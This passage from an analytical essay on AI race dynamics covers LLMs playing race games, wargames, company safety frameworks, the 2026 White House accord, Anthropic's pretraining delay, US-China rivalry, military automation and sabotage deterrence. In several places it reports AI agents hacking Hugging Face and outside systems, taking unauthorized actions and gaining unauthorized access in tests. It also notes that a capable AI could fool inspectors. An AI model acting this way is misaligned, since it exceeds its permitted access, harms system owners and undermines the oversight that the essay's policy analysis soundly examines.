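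Most of the models were also much more uniform than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every player's race into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while all of Opus's races fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's into three. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, with about half of its races fitting none of the patterns. A simple classifier given only these five rounds correctly identified Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 97% of the time but people only 33%, because their play overlapped with that of several models. An average close to people's can therefore be misleading. GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate was almost the same as people's, but its rival's last move, the best predictor of what people did, was a very weak predictor of what the model would do next.

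The instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt and varied the executive's appetite for risk across six levels. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So if a company let such a model make its decisions, a sentence in the prompt could make those decisions cautious or reckless.

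It is hard to tell whether the models understood the game. The detailed test of comprehension used a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. Its choices also depended on the story around the game. In a story about technology it never chose Unsafe, whatever the risk, but in other stories with the same rules it chose Unsafe up to a third of the time.

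The models' training data probably also includes papers on AI races and many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma, since both are online. A model that plays well may therefore be recalling an answer, and one that plays safe may be avoiding a word its developer trained it to avoid. Pham and colleagues tried replacing the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, but they again used Qwen, and the results depended on which letter meant safe. The experiment suggests that one model's behavior is weak evidence of how another model would behave, and even weaker evidence of how people would.

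### Races with more companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These results don't support the view that more competitors make a race steadily more dangerous, or that they make it safer.

GPT-5.4-nano was much more reckless here than in the two-company game, but the payoffs and prompt length also differed, so the extra rival may not be the reason. Each result also comes from only ten races per level of risk.

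With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When the prompt described an executive with a large appetite for risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. As in the human experiment, this may be because players who took more risks were more likely to get ahead.

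### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games let players do much more than choose between two buttons. In Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2018, four teams usually play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. A full session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

Each turn represents two years. A team decides which AI technologies to research and can take two policy actions of its own invention, such as blockading Taiwan or poaching a rival's researchers. It can keep these choices secret. Once every team has chosen, a facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. A team that builds the most advanced AI in the game then has to roll to find out whether that AI is safe.

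Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, looked back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In at least 25 of them, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Several things happened again and again:

- Companies stressed safety to governments but neglected it in their own research.
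- Governments reacted to the last problem while companies created the next one.
- Teams stole each other's models or research secrets, often without the victim noticing until late in the game.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.
- Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly, and usually at least one party broke it.

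No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, even though many players knew the risks well and the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay in almost every game. Some games included an earlier pause in development, and those games often ended better.

The evidence comes mostly from the memories of three facilitators, who filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Their accounts are not independent, because they helped design the game and write the paper, and they regularly compared notes while running sessions. A fourth author, who had run none of the games, guided them through a structured discussion.

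Some of the patterns in play also come from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so governments falling behind in the game is poor evidence that real ones will. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each team whether it wants to defect, which could suggest the idea to players.

A session also has to end, so a team that cheats near the end doesn't have to fear years of retaliation. The threats that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model would therefore be much weaker. The dice roll is also the climax of an afternoon spent building a superintelligence, so a player who would never take that gamble in reality may well want to see how it turns out.

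For these reasons, the games provide little evidence about how *often* any of this would happen. They are more useful for finding moves that a formal model leaves out, such as theft. Most models of racing assume that a leader keeps its lead until a rival catches up through its own work, but players quickly realized that they could steal the lead.

### Exercises with officials

The think tank RAND runs shorter exercises in which participants advise a government during an imagined crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts its total in the hundreds.

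In many of these sessions, players respond to a disaster rather than decide whether to race. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and other experts, who had to respond to a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-made virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in a crisis involving AI.

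*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six sessions of a RAND scenario about a race. Participants learned that China was starting a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had already crossed a threshold it called AGI, and asked the US government for help.

Participants who thought the first to reach AGI would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive action. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. This fits the stag hunt analysis, in which a bigger prize favors racing and a bigger danger favors restraint. But some participants may have decided what to do first and then adopted beliefs that justified it.

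No team played China, whose moves were scripted. The sessions therefore show what advice an American president might hear, but not whether two wary governments would end up racing. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. In the formal models, the answer is an assumption about how decisive the race is.

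## Competition among AI companies

Each leading AI developer publishes a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it intends to have in place before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities. Several of these frameworks have allowed the company to use weaker safeguards if a competitor does.

### Clauses for a careless rival

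The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most detailed clause of this kind. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has released such a model, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

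Google DeepMind described the safeguards in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a clause much like OpenAI's. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

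Anthropic's change is the best-documented case of rivalry altering a safety rule, because the company gave competition as the reason, though it might have blamed its rivals for a change it wanted anyway. The OpenAI and Google clauses are weaker evidence because they show only what the two companies were prepared to do, and a company can keep such a clause for years without using it.

The reasoning behind these clauses holds for some dangers but not others. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one unguarded model, a second adds little risk. But each model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate risk. If four labs each have an independent 2% chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one is about 8%, and each lab's own 2% stays the same however careless the others are.

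OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than a rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but the promise still lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the loosest restrictions in the industry determine the danger.

### Testing, releases and investors

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, while some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, which could also be true and would have shortened the tests even without competition. But one GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Whatever the reason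 for shortening the tests, a one-week test could easily miss such capabilities.

There is less evidence for 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report came out on 29 September, halfway through a speech in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was launching products meant to make AI more independent. The executives may have dismissed the warnings to keep up with Anthropic and Google, or because they thought the warnings were wrong. A memo citing a competitor's launch date, for example, would be evidence of rivalry.

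The rapid releases of autumn 2026 may also have a cause other than competition. Amodei attributes the acceleration since the summer primarily to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A company with the same tools and no rivals would also have had more models to release. Competition probably affects when a company launches a finished model, but release dates alone can't separate the two causes.

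Some evidence suggests that close rivals can still pause training temporarily after a safety incident. In an August newsletter, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had then revealed its own pause. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. It may have helped that both companies were in trouble the same summer, so neither had much reason to fear that the other would pull ahead during a pause.

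Investors are another possible source of pressure. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later it announced that it would delay training its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic was therefore willing to tell shareholders that it was slowing down, at least in its first days as a listed company. Amodei wrote only that the company had decided this "recently", so it is unclear whether it made the decision before or after the listing.

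The delay was also fairly cheap, since it didn't affect the models Anthropic was already selling. In August the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. If a new model would have raised revenue by 20%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.5 billion. A year's delay would cost $13 billion, plus the revenue from any customers who left for a better model in the meantime. Shareholders might object to a loss that large even if they accepted the six-week delay.

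Altman said OpenAI would put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". That suggests he thought public shareholders might make such decisions harder. But according to Basu, OpenAI was at the same time seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want a return.

### From an essay to an accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time about how a dangerous one might behave. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

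The plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, roughly like that of an employee. They check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

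Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, outside evaluators. This follows fairly directly from the models, because a company can accept evaluators on its own without slowing down much, but would fall behind if it accepted a speed limit on its own. Anthropic had already said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Evaluators could also make the second step, a shared speed limit, easier, since rivals need some way to check that everyone is keeping to it.

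In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay, Demis Hassabis endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Goertzel doubted that a slowdown would follow. The endorsements are weak evidence that it would, because they committed nobody to anything.

The first step also drew criticism. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the bank. He also points out that Amodei, though very concerned about the risks, was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's listing. An evaluator without enforcement powers can still tell the public what a company is doing, but the effect depends on whether customers,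 recruits or lawmakers act on that information.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon, which also trains large models, was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

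- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use. They are also meant to stop it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the same day that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

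It originally had no dates. On 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every date so far without its auditor having found anything or searched thoroughly.

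Still, shared deadlines solve a small part of the competitive problem. If hiring an auditor and setting up controls takes a month of senior engineers' time, a company that does it alone falls a little behind, but if all six do it in the same month, their relative positions don't change. The same would be true of a much more demanding precaution if they all took it, but the accord requires far less than that. As Gan concluded, it leaves the reward for speed as large as before.

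### What six weeks of delay buys

In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety-related work.

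StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that this delay is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

Amodei and the forecasters can both be right. Amodei is measuring the harm to Anthropic from competing for six weeks without its newest model. The forecasters are measuring when AI becomes dangerous, and research toward that point continues during the delay. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models through later stages of training, and it can test ideas on small models so that it starts the large one in January with better methods than it had in November.

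A simple calculation shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. Suppose a new model makes a company's research *s* times as fast as the old one does. If the company has to wait *T* days for the new model but continues its research with the old one, it reaches any later goal late by

$$T\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

The company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it. The results for a single wait are as follows.

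| Research with the new model | Effect of a 14-day wait | 42-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% faster | 0.8 days | 2.4 days | 5 days |
| 50% faster | 5 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 21 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 34 days | 72 days |

This calculation is much cruder than the forecasters' model, but it shows what their estimate implies. A six-week wait sets a company back two to three days if what it is waiting for would speed up its research by 5 to 8%. If the next round of pretraining would bring a larger jump, the delay would be longer.

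The table also shows that a wait sets a company back only slightly while AI gives researchers modest help, but by nearly the full length of the wait once AI does most of the research. The lost time adds up if a company waits after every new model. Anthropic's 14-day waits before using each new model for capability research could therefore matter more than the single six-week delay, if the company keeps them up.

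Amodei wants a law that would make this a general rule, with an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Amodei also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a power to block models whose safeguards are too weak for their capabilities.

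Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so would probably need an agreement with China. He would prefer a limit on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related complaint that Amodei offers hardly any argument for his claim that AI will turn out great if everyone does their jobs. A few months of careful work may help a lot if Amodei is right that good choices can make the risk very small, but even five months is a small part of what is needed if the forecasters are right.

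The six-week pause may still make the next Claude model safer, which an estimate of dates doesn't account for. A hundred people working only on safety for six weeks would do almost 12 years of one person's work. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic would have done that work without the pause. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and was about to spend its computing power on later stages anyway. Another replies that if the pause were a cover for racing, somebody inside the company would probably expose it. The outside evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

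A third commenter defends Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic is one of three equally matched labs, the overall chance is about 67%. If it drops out, the chance falls to 60%. But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the others hurry. If its presence lowers every lab's chance of success by 7 percentage points, the benefit is gone, and Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. All of these numbers are guesses, so the argument can justify either staying in the race or leaving it.

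### How competition can make AI safer

Companies also compete to be trusted. At the signing of the accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned." A bank that wants an AI agent to handle its payments will pay more for one that doesn't lose money or leak data, and it can switch to a rival if the agent fails. A monopolist would have less to fear from such a failure, because the bank would have no rival to switch to.

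Suppose a fault in a model has a 1% chance of costing customers 2,000 in total, and the company can remove it for 10. The expected loss is 20, so customers who know about the fault will pay up to 20 more for a model without it. The company therefore gains by fixing it, even if no regulator requires it to. This works only if customers can tell which model has the fault. If they can't, they will pay the same for both, and a company that fixes the fault will be 10 worse off than a rival that doesn't. Published audits would help by giving careful companies evidence to show their customers.

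Rivals can also copy each other's safety practices. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies partly on publishing safety techniques so that other companies can adopt them. He thinks this works best if the careful company is in the lead, but still works to some extent if it isn't. He says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

Safety frameworks seem to have spread by imitation. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had also asked the leading companies for their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, so imitation may not be the whole explanation. Imitation may also be only part of the reason companies accepted outside evaluators. Anthropic promised to admit them on 12 September 2026, and 17 days later six companies agreed to outside audits. Between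 those dates, the White House had its own reason to act, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access during tests.

Bad practices can also spread among companies. When the company best known for promising to stop abandons that promise, its rivals have less reason to make one.

### Learning from a rival's mistakes

Competition can also slow companies down. In Choi and colleagues' model, companies want to be first but also want to learn from others' mistakes, which gives them a reason to wait. An invented example shows when each motive is stronger.

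In a simple example, two companies have similar models ready to launch, and each model has a 10% chance of a fault that would cost its maker 100. A company that lets the other launch first has an 80% chance of discovering any fault in its own model from the rival's trouble. Waiting therefore saves it an average of 0.8 × 10% × 100 = 8, but it loses business by launching second.

If a company loses less than 8 by launching second, each would rather follow than lead, and a useful product may go unreleased while both wait. If it loses more than 8, both launch at once, and neither learns from the other in time. This rush is most wasteful when the two models are very similar, because one company could then have learned the most from the other's experience. If the models are so different that a company would discover its own fault from the other's launch only 20% of the time, waiting would save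 just 2, and launching at the same time would waste little.

Companies that wait should therefore do better when faults show up quickly, do serious damage to the company that has them and are common across the industry, and when customers don't mind switching later. Rushing should be the better strategy if early users get locked in or a lead helps a company build its next model. The leading AI companies are closer to this second situation. But they do learn from each other's accidents. Amodei urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and Anthropic had by then found less severe incidents of its own.

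Now suppose the fault would ruin both companies, whichever one launched it. If both launch at once, the chance of disaster is 12%, with 10% coming from the rival's model and 2% from cases where only the company's own model has the fault. If the company waits, it still faces the 10% from its rival and, when it launches later, the 2% that the rival's launch could not reveal. Because waiting does not reduce this risk, the risk doesn't affect either company's choice, as in Tan's model, and even a tiny first-mover advantage is enough to make both launch at once. They would hold back only if they agreed to do so together.

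Customers don't solve this problem either. In the earlier example, if only 5% of the harm would fall on customers, they would pay only 1 more for a safe model, and a company that spent 10 on the repair would lose 9. A global catastrophe would be an extreme case, since almost all of its victims would have had no say in which model the customers bought.

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and they bought $81 billion of shares. They may have believed the warning. A shareholder who fears a lawsuit against Anthropic can sell its shares and buy Google's, but switching gives no protection against a catastrophe that would destroy both companies.

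## Competition between the United States and China

A government can make its companies' promises legally binding, but no authority can do that for promises between the United States and China. Each government also has tools that no company has, such as export licensing, spies and armed forces.

### What Washington says and does

Three days after Amodei called for a slower pace, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium on AI would make the United States lose its edge over China. He also thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said labs should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026) reported both men's remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper.

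Johnson's argument works best against a long moratorium that only American companies observe. If Chinese labs kept their current pace, they would make up a 93-day lead in about three months, but they would probably need longer. At the ratio in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, they would take about six months to catch up with a paused leader, so the United States would lose only part of its lead in a pause of a few weeks. To argue against a pause that China also observed, Johnson would also have to claim that China would cheat.

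The United States tries to stay ahead mainly by controlling chips. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has not tightened the restrictions every year. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, which suggests that keeping its lead is not the government's only concern.

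Chinese labs have also rented computing power in data centers abroad to use Nvidia's chips without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same day, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) notes the awkward timing.

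The rule could slow Chinese labs considerably. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at launch, and by Raschka's measure its lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. If later releases also launched 64 days behind, doubling the time between them from six months to a year would raise the average lag from about five months to about eight.

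This assumes that Moonshot's next model would also be 64 days behind at launch, which is optimistic for a lab with fewer chips, and that no other Chinese lab released a better model in the meantime. But even if the true figure were twice as high, the lead would be well short of the two years Aschenbrenner wants. The controls also give China more reason to build its own chip industry, which would make later controls less effective.

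### What Beijing says and does

Chinese leaders talk about AI safety more readily than the Trump administration does. At the White House in September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They took much the same positions in November, judging by the title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

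On 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

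The essay is better evidence of what the Party believes than a speech at a summit, because Qiushi's main readers are the Party's own officials. But a law that made Chinese labs delay dangerous models would be much stronger evidence, because China would have to give something up. Beijing has announced that it will write laws faster, but not that they will slow labs down. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is meanwhile courting other countries with open-source AI.

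### How a call for restraint can look like containment

The Chinese experts in Qi's article see little difference between Americans who want to race and those who want to slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, says officials want to keep America's technological dominance and the companies want to stop China from narrowing the gap. When staying ahead gets harder, he says, "you want everyone else to slow down." Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the companies' talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for huge investments that have not produced an overwhelming lead.

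This is commentary for a Party newspaper, and neither man is an expert on AI safety, but their suspicion has a factual basis. In his essay, Amodei asked companies to slow down and urged Washington to strengthen chip controls against China and crack down on distillation, in which one lab trains its model on the output of another's. Amodei thinks the two requests belong together because a country with a bigger lead can spend more time on safety, but a reader in Beijing sees a plan in which everyone slows down and China also loses access to chips.

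This is a security dilemma in Jervis's sense, because the steps Americans would take to make a slowdown safe for themselves would make it more dangerous for China. Beijing also can't tell Washington's defensive steps from its offensive ones. Suppose Beijing starts out thinking it equally likely that Washington wants safety and that it wants containment. A government bent on containment would certainly tighten chip controls, but one that wanted safety might also do so 80% of the time. When the controls come, Beijing's estimate that the aim is containment rises only from 50% to 56%, so they give Beijing little reason to change whatever view it held before.

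A United States offer to give up part of its lead would be more informative. Suppose a government that wanted safety would make such an offer 40% of the time, and one that wanted containment would make it only 5% of the time, as a trick. If Washington made the offer, Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington wanted containment would fall from 50% to 11%. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small step of this kind, and it counts against Ma's prediction that "no company will actually slow down". But it came from a company, 11 days after the government's new chip rule.

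China's proposals are also open to suspicion. Xi's calls for cooperation would suit a country that is behind, especially if cooperation meant sharing technology, and analysts at NIPP expect China to sign a treaty it intends to break. Each side prefers a safety proposal that benefits itself. The proposals may still be sincere, but making them isn't enough to reassure the other side.

### Speed and surprise in military AI

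Armed forces have more reason than companies to value a small lead. A company can still find customers for the second-best chatbot, but an army with the second-fastest air defense may fail to stop an attack. Companies can also follow their rivals' progress through test scores and products, whereas an army may not learn of an enemy's capability until the enemy uses it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two kinds of military advantage AI might bring. One would let a state overwhelm its rivals without defeating their nuclear deterrent, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's power and water systems. The other, a "strategic monopoly", would defeat the nuclear deterrent as well. A state that fears either one can't wait to see whether the weapon works, because by then it may have lost the means to respond. Being ahead is therefore valuable even to a state that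 has no plans to attack.

Speed also creates a dilemma. Imagine a crisis in which winning is worth 10 to either army and losing is worth 0. An army that lets AI act without waiting for human approval wins 70% of the time against one that waits. But each army that lets AI act this way adds a 1% chance of an accidental war, which would be worth -90 to each side.

| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both wait for human approval | 5.0 |
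| Only this army automates | 6.1 |
| Both automate | 3.2 |
| Only the rival automates | 2.1 |

Each side gains 1.1 by automating, whatever its rival does, so both automate and both end up worse off. Only a less reliable system would change this. If each automated army added more than about a 2.2% chance of accidental war, neither side would want to automate. Modest improvements in reliability could therefore increase the danger by making both sides willing to automate, as in Stafford and colleagues' example of autonomous weapons.

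Human approval is slow, but the delay can be valuable. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were coming. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A system built to respond immediately would not have waited for his judgment.

Official US policy has called for both caution and speed. In 2023 the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's AI strategy memo of January 2026 puts more weight on speed. It ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", and it calls for the latest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. In a military memo, "alignment" may mean agreement between offices as much as AI that does what people intend. By one tester's account, some of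 GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took twice as long to find as the 30-day target allows, so the department could easily miss such problems.

China's armed forces expect the same kind of war. Their 2019 white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the agreement that Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and it is unclear whether a drone that picks its own target counts as major.

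In the example, an agreement like this would raise both payoffs from 3.2 to 5. But each army could still gain by cheating, and outsiders can't see whether a human approved an order or whether the software would have waited for approval. The agreement is therefore most likely to hold for decisions that neither government wants to hand over to software anyway, such as starting a war.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

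Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that rivals can restrain each other without trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that no great power would let another build a superintelligence, because the builder could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain the power to dominate its rivals. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has little reason to start. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and claim that the AI superpowers are already in this position.

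The threat of sabotage deters a state from building a superintelligence only if its rival would notice the project in time, could stop it, and would be willing to try, and if the builder believes all of this. The confident state in the earlier example puts the risk of losing control at 2% and expects a payoff of 8 from building a superintelligence alone. Suppose it would lose 4 in wasted investment if the project were sabotaged.

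| Chance that each of the three conditions holds | Chance that the rival stops the project | Builder's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 3.9 |
| 80% | 51% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 73% | −0.7 |
| 95% | 86% | −2.3 |

The threat deters this builder only if the overall chance of sabotage is above two thirds. Sabotage requires every condition to hold, so each one needs a probability of about 87%.

A rival state can easily spot a very large data center from space. Hendrycks and colleagues add that spies could follow the work at most AI companies with a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office chat program. But a data center looks much the same whether it is serving customers or automating AI research, so spies could mistake a harmless project for a bid for dominance. Suppose that one large project in ten is such a bid, and that spies classify a project correctly 90% of the time.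 Half of the projects they flag would then be harmless, and a state that attacked all of them would start many needless conflicts.

Governments may also have too little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that AI could make AI research ten times as fast. A year's work would then take about five weeks, and a government might easily need longer than that to gather the evidence and agree on what to do.

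They answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so states need not rely on spying alone. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets. They call this idea speculative. It also requires each side to trust the AI inspector, which a sufficiently capable AI project might fool.

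The paper describes increasingly severe measures a state could take to stop a rival's AI project, beginning with espionage. Hackers or insiders could then secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, the state could openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply, and finally it could bomb the data center. Moving the data center underground would add several years and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still damage it.

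An attack on a building may only delay the project, because the builder can keep copies of the model elsewhere and its researchers still know what they learned. If the builder has spread the work over many sites, the rival has to hit many of them, which Hendrycks and colleagues put at the top of their escalation ladder, among broader hostilities. Cyberattacks could also become harder as the builder's AI gets better at finding and fixing flaws in its own software. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a state could threaten things other than AI, long before the project was finished. That may well stop the project, but it is ordinary coercion between nuclear powers, with the usual dangers.

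Secret sabotage has a further weakness as a deterrent, because a builder that blames a bug for the failure will fix the bug and start again. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, and the paper describes this as an advantage because it hides the saboteur's work.

Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, at a project that has not yet hurt anybody. In the earlier example with a 20% risk of losing control, a state expects a payoff of −26 if only its rival builds. If sabotage were certain to work and a war would lower the state's payoff by 90, sabotage would be worthwhile as long as the chance of starting a war was below 29%. If sabotage worked only half the time, the limit would be 14%. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a country would take such a risk over research that looked harmless. Progress also comes in small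 steps, none of which may seem worth a war.

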